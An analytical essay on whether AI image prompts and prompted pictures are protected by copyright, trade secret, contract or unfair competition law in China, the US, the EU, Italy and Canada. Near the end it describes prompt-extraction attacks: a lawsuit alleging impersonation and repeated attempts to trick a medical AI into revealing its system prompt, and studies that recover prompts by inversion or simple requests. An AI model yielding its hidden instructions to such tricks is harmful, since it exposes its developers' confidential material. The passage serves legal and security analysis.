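The Beijing Internet Court has been more forgiving about short texts. Its collection of typical cases includes a dispute over a post of about two hundred characters, which a platform had hidden as unlabelled AI content. The court said it was unreasonable to expect drafts of something the user had written on the spot, and that the platform had to explain its finding. The case concerned a contract, and the platform controlled the detection software, so the ruling would not relieve a copyright claimant of the burden of proof. But a prompt writer could cite it in reply to the objection that an honest author always has drafts.

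### The Wuhan series and the protection of single clips

The Jiang'an District People's Court in Wuhan had a much longer process to examine, the making of a series that ran for about an hour. One day after its release, the claimant found that another company had renamed it, posted every episode and inserted advertisements. He Zhengxin and Zheng Yaman report that the court looked at the whole production, from the script and the choice of character designs to the rejection of unsuitable clips and the final editing. It concluded that the creators could foresee the finished series, had real control over it, and used the AI tools only to carry out their plan.

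The court classified the series as an audiovisual work, which gives its makers broader protection than the compilation copyright that Wang Qian would recognise. Copyright in an audiovisual work can cover the moving pictures themselves, so copying a distinctive scene might infringe. The difference didn't matter in Wuhan, where the defendant had copied all 47 episodes.

Wang's refusal to protect single clips is hard to reconcile with *Li v. Liu*. If choosing one picture after several attempts can make that picture a work, choosing one clip from ten times as much footage should sometimes make the clip a work too. A court that accepts Wang's view would have to ask what Li did besides choosing.

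### What a claim to the company's pictures would have faced

The company would have needed to show how it got from each prompt to the picture it posted. City News Service and China IP Law Update describe it entering prompts and obtaining pictures, and neither mentions later corrections. If that was the whole process, its position was close to Feng's, because its prompts, though longer than hers, were still only first requests. If it had rejected early jellyfish images, changed the wording to correct them and edited the image by hand, it could have relied on the half-heart case.

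The two butterfly prompts, which differ by a gemstone and one phrase, might result from such adjustment or might equally be two separate requests. A judge would want to see any images generated between them.

The company would next have had to prove copying. If the art book had printed the company's own picture files, the case would have resembled Li's, and it would not have mattered who controlled UNI2T. But if the defendants had generated their own pictures from the same words, the pictures might have been alike only in the features that the prompts named. A turquoise butterfly on papyrus in Mucha's style is an idea, like half a heart on water. The company would have had to identify a more specific feature that both pictures shared, such as an unusual wing pattern, and show that it reflected the company's own choices and not the model's defaults.

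Even if the company had won, it would have received a modest sum. At the rate in Li's case, 500 yuan a picture, it would have received 3,000 yuan for six pictures, a third of what it asked for.

### How a prompt can be an idea and its writer an author

The Huangpu court treated a list of visual features as an idea for a picture, but the Beijing court held that Li was the author of a picture largely because he had typed such a list and adjusted it. Li's contribution to the image consisted almost entirely of words and numbers, so the fact that one case was about words and the other about an image does not by itself explain the difference between the rulings.

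A better explanation is that a first prompt does not make anyone the author of a picture, since thousands of different pictures would satisfy it. Once one of them is on the screen, the user can respond to its particular lines and colours, rejecting a face, moving the light or correcting a heart until they settle on one result. These decisions are about a concrete picture, which is the level at which expression is judged in copyright law. The prompts are then useful as evidence of what the user decided, even if copyright does not protect their wording.

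Li Yang and Xing Hetong (2024), in *论人工智能生成内容在著作权法中的定性*, defend protection on similar lines. They regard AI as a tool and do not think randomness rules out copyright. They argue that a court should judge the finished picture, as it would a photograph, and may use the prompts as supporting evidence. But they also say the picture's originality comes from the user's selection and arrangement of prompts. This brings the difficulty back, because a selection too ordinary to be original cannot do much to make the picture original.

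Zhang objects to the comparison with photography because a camera mechanically records what the photographer has already seen and framed, whereas a generative model transforms an instruction in its own way. Zhang warns that if courts ignore this difference, they will start to judge originality, and the similarity between two pictures, by what people had in mind rather than by what appears in the pictures. They would also shift responsibility for infringement from whoever carried out an act to whoever conceived it.

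Zhang would still protect some AI pictures, provided the author visualised the picture, had enough control for that conception to be an effective cause of the result, and has records to prove it. Wan and Li argue that the machine weakens the link between what a person does and what results, and that even very elaborate instructions do not necessarily point to a definite picture or make it original.

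The Beijing court considered whether Li was more like a customer than an artist. A customer who commissions a painting and describes what it should show is normally not its author. The court said Li's case was different because a painter has a will and makes choices, while an AI model has no free will and is not a legal person. It concluded that there was no other possible author, so Li was simply using a tool.

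That conclusion doesn't follow. A picture may have no author at all, so the lack of a rival author does not make the customer one. The comparison also concerns what the customer contributed, which is the same whether a painter or a machine fills in the rest.

Zhang's conditions would give the right result in most of these cases. Lin would pass easily, because he corrected the hearts in Photoshop and had the AI tool work from the corrected picture. The makers of the Wuhan series would probably pass too, and Feng would fail. Li's case is harder. He had a dusk portrait in mind and got one, but changing the seed and using a few general terms gave him little control over the face. A court could reasonably protect his picture against someone who copied all of it, as Liu did, but refuse to stop others from making similar portraits.

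Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径*, goes further than Zhang and opposes copyright in AI output generally. Cao acknowledges that Chinese courts and scholars increasingly favour protection but argues that it would distort incentives and shrink the material that others can freely use. Cao would make an exception for original compilations of AI output but would subject them to a statutory licence, which lets others use a work without permission, usually for a fee. Under this approach, the company would have had no claim to any single picture, though it might have had one to an original compilation of them.

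### Whether Shanghai's ruling was the first on prompts

The Zhangjiagang court had refused to protect Feng's prompts more than seven months before the Huangpu decision, according to China Law Insight, a blog by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. Barry Sookman's *Copyright in AI prompts Chinese court ruling on generative AI and originality* (2026) nonetheless called the Huangpu decision a case of first impression, meaning the court had no earlier decision to follow, and the Shanghai High People's Court took a similar view.

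The two courts may not have given the question the same attention. Technology's Legal Edge describes Feng's case in much more detail and mentions no ruling on the prompts, only on the pictures and the chairs. The Zhangjiagang court may have dealt with the prompts in a sentence or two before reaching its main conclusion. The Huangpu court had to rule on them because the company claimed nothing else. The Shanghai ruling is the first known Chinese judgment in a case brought solely over prompts, and the first in Shanghai on the subject.

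The agreement between the two courts matters more than the order of their decisions. A lawyer arguing in another province that stock prompts are not works can cite courts in both Shanghai and Jiangsu. If the Suzhou court did dismiss Feng's appeal, a higher court also upheld the Jiangsu decision, though it did not necessarily endorse all of the lower court's reasons.

### What selection as a typical case adds

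China has several kinds of model case, and they carry different weight:

- A **guiding case** comes from the Supreme People's Court, and other courts are expected to follow its approach in similar disputes.
- A **reference case** is one that the Supreme People's Court has accepted into its national case database. Judges should search the database and consider similar cases, but cannot use one as the legal basis for a judgment.
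- A **typical case** can come from a court at any level and creates no duty to follow it.

The Huangpu decision had none of these labels when Aaron Wininger wrote about it in March 2026, but by early May the Shanghai High People's Court had published it as a typical case. City News Service does not report that it became a guiding or reference case, so it gained publicity and approval but no binding force.

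The approval still matters within Shanghai because the High People's Court supervises the city's other courts. Its vice president, Cao Jie, called prompts the "starting point" of AI creation and said clear rules on them were crucial to the industry. A Shanghai district judge deciding a case about another list of style words would have good reason to reach the same result, while a judge in Beijing or Guangdong would have less reason to, beyond the quality of the argument.

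Publishing the ruling as an example does not settle what legal point it stands for. City News Service's summary emphasises the prompts' simple form and conventional terms. It leaves out the court's remarks about artistic beauty and the lines and colours of a painting. Those remarks were the least convincing parts of the reasoning, and later courts could sensibly leave them out too.

*上海：以法治引领人工智能产业创新发展* (Wang Yingge, 2026) reports on a conference that the High People's Court held in October with East China University of Political Science and Law. More than 50 people attended, including judges from the high courts of Beijing, Guangdong and the Yangtze Delta. The organisers said they wanted to draw rules from typical cases and make the law more predictable for the industry. The three topics were infringement by AI output, training data and the liability of platforms, so copyright in prompts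 does not seem to be the most pressing question for these courts.

### What the Supreme People's Court left open

The Supreme People's Court could have settled some of this in its opinion of 7 September 2026 but chose not to. According to the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), articles 12 to 16 of the 24-article opinion deal with intellectual property. They cover liability for infringement, open-source software, patents, technology contracts and the use of data, but none of them defines when AI output is a work.

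The omission was deliberate, according to Jiang Peishan's account of how the court prepared the document, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026). The drafters thought that AI was still at an early stage and that courts had too little experience with it, so they did not address the copyright status of AI output or whether developers may train models on other people's works without permission. They plan to guide judges through reference cases and answers on Fadawang, an online service where judges submit legal questions, and to write a firm rule when conditions are ready. The court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body, approved this approach.

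According to An, the drafters gave a further reason in their commentary: no country had yet made a rule on whether AI output can have copyright. This is too sweeping, because the United Kingdom created a category of "computer-generated works" in 1988, as Zhang notes. But the drafters were right that Chinese judges and scholars disagree, as the dispute over Li's portrait shows.

The omission matters very little for the company's six prompts because a person wrote them, so a court can follow or reject the Huangpu reasoning without waiting for guidance on AI output. A claim to the company's pictures would be much less predictable, because a single reference case could favour either Li's position or Feng's.

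The opinion does address prompts in article 7, under which a user is liable for the harm if they maliciously enter infringing prompts to make an AI system generate infringing content. Once the victim notifies the provider, the provider must take measures such as blocking the relevant instructions. Being responsible for bad output does not make someone the author of good output, though a claimant might argue that it does. Liability depends on causing harm and being at fault, and a user can meet both conditions with a prompt that has no originality.

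More rules are likely, since China's current five-year plan calls for rules on who owns AI-generated material, and the State Council's intellectual property plan for the same period calls for better rules on protecting it. Until those rules are issued, the most useful thing for a lawyer to watch for would be a reference case on an AI picture, because it would show which of the district courts' approaches the Supreme People's Court prefers.

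## Deciding the same claim under other countries' law

The Shanghai judgment does not settle whether copyright protects the six prompts outside China. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, a work can be protected in one country even if it is not protected in its home country, and a court normally applies the law of the country where the copying took place. The company could have had a reason to sue in the United States, because Midjourney is a Californian company and probably stored the UNI2T user's copies there.

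The table gives the likely results under three other legal systems. It separates the text from the pictures because a person can own one without owning the other.

| Law | What originality requires | The six prompts as text | The company's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Independent creation and a little creativity | Probably not protected, but close | Not protected if the company only typed prompts |
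| European Union | The author's own intellectual creation | Probably not protected | Probably not protected without later human choices |
| Canada | Skill and judgment that is more than trivial | About an even chance | Unsettled |

### The words under American law

The leading American case on originality, *Feist v. Rural* (1991), was about a telephone directory. Feist, which published directories for larger areas, copied listings from Rural, a Kansas telephone company, after Rural refused to license them. Feist's directory had 1,309 listings identical to Rural's, including four that Rural had invented to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist, because it found nothing original in a list of names, towns and numbers in alphabetical order.

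Like the Huangpu court, the Supreme Court did not accept hard work as a substitute for creativity. But it set a very low threshold for creativity, saying that "even a slight amount will suffice". Sookman points out that *Feist* does not emphasise personal expression, which the Huangpu court required. The company's choice of a rare jellyfish and a matching gemstone would therefore have counted for more in an American court, at least on originality.

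The company would have had more trouble with a Copyright Office regulation that excludes words and short phrases, such as names, titles and slogans. The regulation also excludes a "mere listing of ingredients or contents", which describes prompt five fairly well. It sets no minimum number of words. In 1989 a federal appeals court protected the true-or-false statements in a well-known personality test because they were complete sentences, whereas the six prompts consist almost entirely of fragments.

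Fragments can still form a work if someone combines them in an original way. The federal appeals court that covers California considered this in *Satava v. Lowry* (2003). Satava made sculptures of brightly coloured jellyfish inside clear glass, and Lowry made similar ones. The court said that a combination of unprotected elements qualifies only if there are enough of them and their selection and arrangement are original enough. It found that a colourful, upright jellyfish in a glass dome with a rounded top did not qualify. Satava's copyright could cover smaller details, such as the curl of particular tentacles, but only against virtually identical copies.

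Such narrow protection would have been enough for the company, since the UNI2T text was identical to its own. But the company's combination of stock elements is about as conventional as Satava's.

A more recent case helps the company a little. On 29 September 2026, another federal appeals court ruled that copyright protects the headnotes in Westlaw, a legal database, according to the legal blog IP Update. A headnote is a short summary of one legal point in a judgment, and people mostly use it as a research tool. However, the editor who writes it has to decide which point matters and how to express it in a sentence or two. The company made a similar decision about content when it chose what to ask for, but it did very little to decide how to express it.

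An American court would probably refuse to protect any of the prompts separately, though with much less certainty than in Shanghai. Prompt six has the best chance of protection, because it is the longest and has some unusual phrases, such as "Detailed description of biological signs". Prompt three, the shortest, has the worst chance.

The second version of prompt five should fail the Huangpu court's test, but it might well pass in the United States because it turned the list into three ordinary sentences. Its protection would be so narrow that anyone could avoid infringing it by rephrasing. Registration would also help, because American courts presume that a copyright is valid if its owner registered it within five years of first publication. However, the Copyright Office might well refuse to register the prompts because it considers them short phrases.

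### What the Copyright Office said about prompts

The Shanghai defendants claimed that the US Copyright Office treats prompts as unprotected ideas. Their claim closely follows a sentence in the Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025). But the report deals with copyright in AI output, and in that sentence the Office was explaining why typing a prompt does not make someone the author of the resulting picture. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts do not alone provide sufficient control".

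The Office had said in a footnote to its March 2023 registration guidance that the text of some prompts may be creative enough for copyright, but that this does not make the material generated from them copyrightable. The defendants therefore cited the report on a question it was not about. The Office's position on the question before the Shanghai court was much the same as the court's, since both accept that some prompts may qualify.

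The report includes an example that closely resembles the company's prompts. The Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, plus keywords such as "cinematic" and "intricate". Gemini supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand to hold the newspaper. The Office reasoned that the person who typed the prompt had not decided any of these details. It also compared revising and rerunning a prompt to rolling the dice again. On this view, most of the adjustments that helped Li win his case in Beijing would have done little to support a copyright claim.

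A user can still own any of their original expression that remains perceptible in the output. If a model rendered Brother Anselm's inscription in the picture, the user could claim that sentence but not the rest of the image.

The Office had already made a similar division in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with a human author and Midjourney pictures. The Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement but refused it for the images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). But the author had written that text for readers, so the decision does not show how the Office would treat the words of a prompt.

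American courts do not have to follow the Office's view, although they often find it persuasive. Sookman doubts whether the Office's categorical position on control is accurate. An image model that let users specify every line would weaken the Office's reasoning about pictures, but it would not affect whether the six prompts are original as text.

### Thaler, Allen and the picture

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his AI system named as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the courts upheld the refusal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place the ruling that a work must have a human author, without deciding whether that ruling was correct. A person wrote the company's six prompts, so *Thaler* does not affect them.

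*Allen v. Perlmutter* is more relevant to the company's pictures. Jason Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He said he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. The Copyright Office refused to register the picture because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney had generated, and he sued in federal court in Colorado.

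Allen asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on 25 August 2025, and the Office made a similar request. He compared his use of AI to photography. The Office replied that he was claiming expression that Midjourney had created, according to Law360's case tracker *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which lists William J. Martínez as the judge. The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* lists no filing after Allen's reply of 16 January 2026. No ruling had emerged by early December, so the case was probably still undecided.

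A victory for Allen would do more for people who revise a picture hundreds of times than for the company, which may have entered each prompt only once. It would not directly help anyone claim copyright in a prompt's wording. If Allen loses, the company will almost certainly have no American copyright in pictures it made by prompting alone, but it could still claim any parts it later painted or edited itself.

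### The author's own intellectual creation

Each European Union member state has its own copyright law, but the Court of Justice has developed a common test of originality, which requires a work to be its author's own intellectual creation. The Court first applied this standard to newspaper text in *Infopaq International v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009).

Infopaq was a Danish company that monitored the press for its clients. It scanned newspapers, searched them for keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words on either side. Danish publishers objected to the copying. The Court looked for creativity in how an author combines words, not in the single words, as it later did with keywords in the SAS case. An extract of eleven words could therefore be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. The Court left Danish judges to decide whether particular extracts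 did so, so *Infopaq* does not establish that every eleven-word extract is protected.

The six prompts are all more than twice as long as the extracts in Infopaq, so their length would not rule them out. The EU test also does not include grammar, narrative or artistic beauty. The company could answer those objections better than it could in Shanghai, but it would still have to show free and creative choices that reflect its author's personality. Sookman thinks the Huangpu court's description of originality might well be recognisable in the EU, and the two tests are very close on this point.

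Two later rulings would count against the company. One is *Football Dataco v. Yahoo* (2012), which concerned fixture lists for English and Scottish football. The Court said that a work is not original if technical considerations or rules leave no room for creative freedom. The company's argument that the technology called for a list would therefore weaken its case here too.

The second ruling, *Funke Medien v. Germany* (2019), concerned military reports that a newspaper group had published online. The Court said such reports are not original if the information in them largely determines how it is expressed. This fits "Papyrus" and "Mirror symmetry" quite well, but less well where the company had a real choice, as with "Gorgeous gold inlaid wooden picture frame". Even there, most of the words describe what the frame should look like.

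German courts have had to decide how original a single sentence must be for copyright protection. In 2011 a Munich court protected a line by the comedian Karl Valentin: "Mögen hätte ich schon wollen, aber dürfen habe ich mich nicht getraut." It means roughly that he would have wanted to like to, but did not dare to be allowed. The idea is ordinary, but Valentin distorted the grammar to make it funny. In 2017 a court in Bielefeld refused to protect a tweet in which a user asked when sex, drugs and rock 'n' roll had become lactose intolerance, veganism and Helene Fischer, a German pop singer.

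The company's prompts would probably fail in Germany, since none of them is as witty as the tweet. They would likely fail elsewhere in the EU too. That outcome is somewhat more certain there than in the United States, because European courts look for a personal contribution and not just slight creativity. Adding another twenty keywords would be unlikely to change this. A sentence with a twist like Valentin's might be protected, but the protection would cover only that sentence.

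### Prague, Munich and Genoa

European courts have mostly encountered prompts as evidence in disputes over pictures. The Municipal Court in Prague decided one such case in 2023. The claimant had asked DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a business contract in a formal setting, such as a Prague law office, showing only their hands. A law firm then used the picture on its website. The claimant lost because no human had created the picture, and because his own statement was the only evidence that his prompt had produced it. The court suggested that the prompt was at most a theme or idea, which Czech copyright law does not protect.

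The Prague prompt was in complete sentences, unlike the company's prompts, but this did not help the claimant. He had not claimed the wording as a literary work, so the court's remark is weak authority on that point, though it suggests that a Czech court would be unsympathetic to the six prompts.

The Munich Local Court reached a similar result about pictures in February 2026, when it refused to protect three logos that a user had made with generative AI. It accepted that a user might own an output if their creative choices were clearly recognisable in it, but found that effort spent on prompts was not enough.

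The Court of Genoa considered Italian Brainrot, a much more famous set of AI-generated pictures, in an order of 6 November 2026, exactly a year after the Shanghai judgment. The pictures show characters with mock-Italian names, which children share online. A French rights company and two creators, one based in Indonesia and the other in Brazil, asked for an urgent injunction against a range of trading cards, figures, sticker albums and a magazine. *Tung Tung Tung Sahur, il tribunale di Genova respinge i creator* (Dosi, 2026) identifies the disputed character as Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a bat, and reports that the cards and stickers remain on sale.

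*Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) is the most detailed account in English, though the newsletter relies on other outlets' reading of the order. The claimants gave the court a reconstructed ChatGPT session with six prompts, plus a seventh whose result the creator had discarded. The session lasted about 14 minutes, rounded by the judge to "only 15 minutes". The judge accepted that the session might have some value as circumstantial evidence but found that it did not indicate a work of authorship. An unsigned list of characters and an unproven description of the creative process did not help the claimants' case. They had to pay about €8,059 towards the other side's legal fees.

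Italy had changed its law a year earlier, and the order is an early application of the new wording. The Italian lawyer Serpieri (2025) quotes the amended Article 1, which protects works that people create with the help of AI if they result from the author's intellectual work. To explain what "help" means, Serpieri cites a 2024 decision by the Paris Court of Appeal about the artist Maurizio Cattelan and Daniel Druet, who sculpted wax figures for him. An artist keeps the credit for a creative contribution if the person who carries it out only follows the artist's directions for staging and placing the sculptures.

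The company gave Midjourney much less direction than that, so its pictures would probably not qualify for protection under the Italian provision unless it could prove that it had made further choices. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, likewise concludes from the Genoa case that creators must be able to prove they are the authors.

The 15 minutes should not have mattered much by themselves, since a good cartoonist can draw an original character in less time. The order is easier to defend as a decision about evidence, because the reconstructed session and the unsigned list did not show enough of the creator's own choices. The order is also only interim, and a court with better evidence could decide the copyright question differently. The claimants kept a separate unfair competition claim for a full trial.

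An American court may have to consider the same character. Do Big Studios, which makes the video game *Steal a Brainrot*, has asked a California court to rule that the rights in Tung Tung Sahur do not exist, according to WNYC's *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art*. The California court records describe seven prompts in 15 minutes, which matches the Genoa account. Mark McKenna, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told WNYC that the character could have a chance of American copyright because the standard for originality is "pretty low". He is right about originality, but the Copyright Office's main objection to prompted pictures is that the user did not control the expression. Mementum Lab, the French company that represents the creator, has so far avoided the issue by relying on trademark law.

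The Genoa claimants wanted to control a character, not the words that produced it, so the order does not show how an Italian court would treat a prompt as a literary work, even though both cases happened to involve six prompts.

### Skill and judgment in Canada

The company would have its best chance in Canada, where a work need not be creative in the sense of being novel or unique. In *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004), legal publishers sued over photocopies that a Toronto law library made for lawyers. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a work is original if it is more than a mere copy and its author used skill and judgment to produce it. Skill means knowledge, developed aptitude or practised ability, and judgment means forming an opinion by comparing possible options. Producing the work must take more skill and judgment than a purely mechanical exercise would.

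The Court said that changing the typeface of an existing text, for example, would be too trivial to create a new work. It also refused to protect judicial decisions in which the publishers had only added details such as the case name and corrected minor errors. But it protected the publishers' headnotes and a topical index to a book of tax cases. The index listed the cases under short headings and summarised each in a phrase or so.

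The index resembles the six prompts more closely than any text in the American or European cases does. It consisted of short phrases, had a practical purpose and told no story. However, its compiler had to understand each decision well enough to reduce it to a phrase, whereas the company chose most of its phrases from terms already in common use. Even so, assembling a prompt that reliably produces an old encyclopedia page takes some knowledge of art styles and of how Midjourney responds to words.

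Evidence of testing would help the company more in Canada than in Shanghai. If the company had tried "parchment", "vellum" and "papyrus", compared the results and kept "papyrus", that would be the kind of comparison that the Canadian definition of judgment describes. Canadian law would not require the choice to be personal. A defendant could reply that the company was judging pictures, not wording, but the company was also choosing which words to keep.

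The prompts' length is the main reason to doubt that the claim would succeed in Canada. In 1939 the Privy Council in London, then the final court for Canadian appeals, refused to protect the title of the song "The Man Who Broke the Bank at Monte Carlo" against a film company that used it for a film. The prompts are three to four times as long as that title, but a judge might still see each one as a set of labels. Canada also excludes ideas from copyright, so the defendants could repeat their argument that the prompts contained only ideas.

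Sookman mentions that Anglo-Canadian law has traditionally treated a literary work as the expression of thought in print or writing. This definition comes from a 1916 English case about examination papers and does not require literary quality. A Canadian judge would therefore have little reason to require narrative and linguistic structure, as the Huangpu court did. The company's chances in Canada look about even, but that forecast is uncertain because there appears to be no Canadian judgment on copyright in a prompt. Dated drafts showing that the company compared different wordings would probably decide the case in its favour, while proof that it had filled in somebody else's template would probably defeat the claim.

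Canadian law on AI pictures is no clearer. In 2021 the copyright office registered *Suryast*, a picture an Indian lawyer made with an AI painting program, and listed the program as a co-author. The office does not check whether a work is original before registering it, so the entry proves very little. In 2024 a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa asked the Federal Court to cancel the registration or remove the program's name. If the court decides that choosing the inputs and settings took enough skill and judgment, the company could make a similar argument about its own pictures. It would still need a separate claim to stop anyone from copying the prompts.

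## Protecting and reusing prompts without copyright

Copyright rarely protects a keyword prompt, so Jung advises companies to rely mainly on secrecy and contracts. Unfair competition law is a weaker alternative, and copyright in an edited picture covers only the picture. Secrecy works best for a prompt that nobody outside the business has seen. The Shanghai company could no longer rely on secrecy by the time it found the UNI2T account.

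### The three conditions for a trade secret

Chinese law protects commercial information as a **trade secret** if the public does not know it, it has commercial value, and its holder takes suitable measures to keep it confidential. The State Administration for Market Regulation explains these conditions in *商业秘密保护规定* (2026), rules in force since 1 June 2026. The rules govern complaints to the regulator, not lawsuits, but the definition comes from the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which courts also apply.

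| Condition | The six prompts as posted | The same prompts kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Not publicly known | Not met: people could read them on Midjourney | Uncertain: much of the wording describes what the pictures show |
| Commercial value | Possibly met, if they saved time or attracted customers | Possibly met |
| Confidentiality measures | Not met: no sign of any | Met if the company limited access and bound its staff to secrecy |

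Information counts as public if people in the field can get it from an open source, so showing that few people had looked at the company's gallery would not have helped its case.

Stock terms are less of a problem for trade secret protection than for copyright. Under the trade secret rules, someone who reorganises or improves public information can create new information that qualifies as secret. *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护*, by the lawyers Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu (2026), discusses a Shenzhen case in which a recommendation algorithm could be a trade secret even though it used existing models. The Supreme People's Court chose that decision as a typical case in 2025.

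But under the rules, a simple combination of a product's structure, materials or parts also counts as public if people in the field can see it by looking at the product. The same reasoning fits prompt two quite well, even though the prompt produces a picture rather than a machine. Anyone who sees a symmetrical butterfly on papyrus in Mucha's style already knows most of what the prompt specifies.

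A tested library of prompts would be a stronger trade secret. Failed experiments can have value under the rules, so a record of forty wordings that did not work could qualify along with the one that did. The Huangpu court gave no credit for laborious revision, but having the results would save a competitor time.

### What regulators and courts have decided

No Chinese court appears to have ruled on prompts as trade secrets, but the market regulator in Hangzhou has. *市场监管总局公布六起侵犯商业秘密典型案例* (Wan Jing, 2026) describes the case of an algorithm expert surnamed Sun, who led the development of a specialised AI review model at a Hangzhou company and had signed a confidentiality agreement. In December 2023, while still employed there, Sun used a spouse's identity to set up another company. In June 2024, Sun sent the new company's developers the employer's prompt templates, review rules and annotation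 standards for use in a similar model.

Industry experts concluded that these materials together formed a scheme that met all three conditions. On 28 May 2026 the regulator ordered Sun to stop and to pay a fine of 350,000 yuan. It is dealing with the second company separately.

China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* emphasises that natural-language materials can be trade secrets independently of any source code. That is useful to prompt writers, but the finding was about a combination of templates and rules, not a single template. The case also involved an employee with a confidentiality agreement who took the materials from inside the company, which is not comparable to a stranger copying a public image prompt.

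The fine went to the state. As China IP Law Update notes, a company that wants compensation must bring a separate civil case. But the two procedures can support each other. In another of the regulator's six cases, about metal powder for making computer chips, experts disagreed on whether the technology was secret. Officials advised the owner to sue because the burden-of-proof rules are more favourable in a civil case. The court then obtained the evidence the officials had collected, and the owner won at both court levels.

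The best-known American dispute ended without a ruling on secrecy. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for medical professionals, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts in February 2025. The case concerned a **system prompt**, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user types a question. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had impersonated a medical provider in Florida to get access, then tried dozens of times to trick the model into revealing how it worked.

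According to *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, Pathway replied that system prompts lose any reasonable expectation of secrecy once users' conversations expose them. OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025, after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in another suit. In a column that November, the law firm Troutman (2025) still treated it as an open question whether details that a model freely gives out can be a trade secret.

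Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) compares system prompts with the source code of software sold to the public. Source code can stay secret because it is difficult to work out from the finished program, whereas a model may reveal its prompt to someone who simply asks. This suggests that a developer has hardly kept a prompt secret if an ordinary question reveals it, but that the prompt is not easy to obtain if extracting it takes a false identity and dozens of attempts, as OpenEvidence alleged. The Chinese rules would probably favour OpenEvidence on those facts, because they treat fraud and the exploitation of technical vulnerabilities as improper means.

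### How secrecy can fail without a leak

Trade secret law does not protect against someone who discovers the same information independently. Chinese rules also generally allow people to analyse a product they obtained from a public source. A company that keeps a prompt secret can therefore still lose its advantage once the pictures are on sale.

In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested how well software can reconstruct a prompt from a picture. They collected more than 60,000 pairs of prompts and pictures from a public gallery, then trained one model to describe a picture's subject and another to recognise the style words in its prompt. The combined guesses were closer to the original prompts than those of three existing methods. The researchers measured similarity, so a good score does not mean that the software recovered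 the exact text.

People can also guess prompts from pictures. In *Promptly Yours?* (2024), Trinh, Spracklen and colleagues asked volunteers to infer the prompts behind AI pictures, then generated new pictures from the guesses. The new pictures were moderately similar to the originals, but less similar than pictures generated from the real prompts. Combining the volunteers' guesses with machine-generated ones did not improve on the volunteers' guesses alone.

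These results are bad for prompt owners even without exact recovery, because a competitor who wants a similar butterfly can use different words that work about as well as the company's 26.

Text systems can expose a prompt's wording more exactly. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct hidden prompts from the probabilities a language model assigned to each possible next word. They recovered 27% of the prompts exactly with Meta's Llama 2. Many commercial services do not give users all of those probabilities. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tried simple requests on 11 language models and often obtained the hidden prompt. Newer models may resist such requests better, but a developer should not put anything in a system prompt that would do serious harm if a user read it.

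An owner can also reveal a secret prompt while trying to protect it. *人工智能提示词：美国新型的知识产权形式* (2026), an article on American law, notes that an applicant for copyright registration must deposit a copy of the text, and that a defendant in a copyright case will probably be entitled to see it. A patent application normally becomes public too. The Shanghai judgment set out all six prompts, so they would have lost any secrecy they still had.

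### Binding other people by contract

A contract can cover a prompt that is neither original nor secret enough for the law to protect. A design studio's contract, for example, might require a freelancer to use the studio's prompts only for its projects, delete them afterwards and pay a fixed sum for any breach. The fixed sum can help when loss is hard to prove, although a Chinese court may reduce it if it far exceeds the actual loss.

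Jung recommends that outsourcing contracts list prompts both as confidential information and as something the contractor must deliver. Otherwise a client may receive the finished pictures but have no right to the prompts that produced them. The article on American law adds that contracts with AI providers should forbid them from training models on the client's prompts.

The main weakness is that a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a stranger controlled UNI2T, the company had no agreement to enforce against them. (Midjourney's terms were an agreement between each user and Midjourney, not between users.)

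Under Chinese trade secret rules, a third party infringes by using a secret if they knew or should have known that an employee or business partner had wrongly disclosed it. Officials consider factors such as the price paid and how the third party obtained the information. A studio that cheaply buys a rival's entire prompt library from the rival's former designer would have trouble claiming innocence. The designer may still use general skills learned at work, such as knowing that an artist's name affects a picture more than the word "intricate" does.

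### Unfair competition and edited pictures

Someone whose prompt is protected by neither secrecy nor a contract can still argue that a competitor acted dishonestly. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has a general clause requiring businesses to act in good faith and follow business ethics. Courts can use this clause against conduct that no specific rule covers.

The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) said in September that courts should apply the clause cautiously, to new conduct that is seriously harmful and clearly blameworthy. One of its nine typical cases involved a business that used AI to mass-produce reviews of another company's software and draw customers to its own. None of the nine appears to concern prompts.

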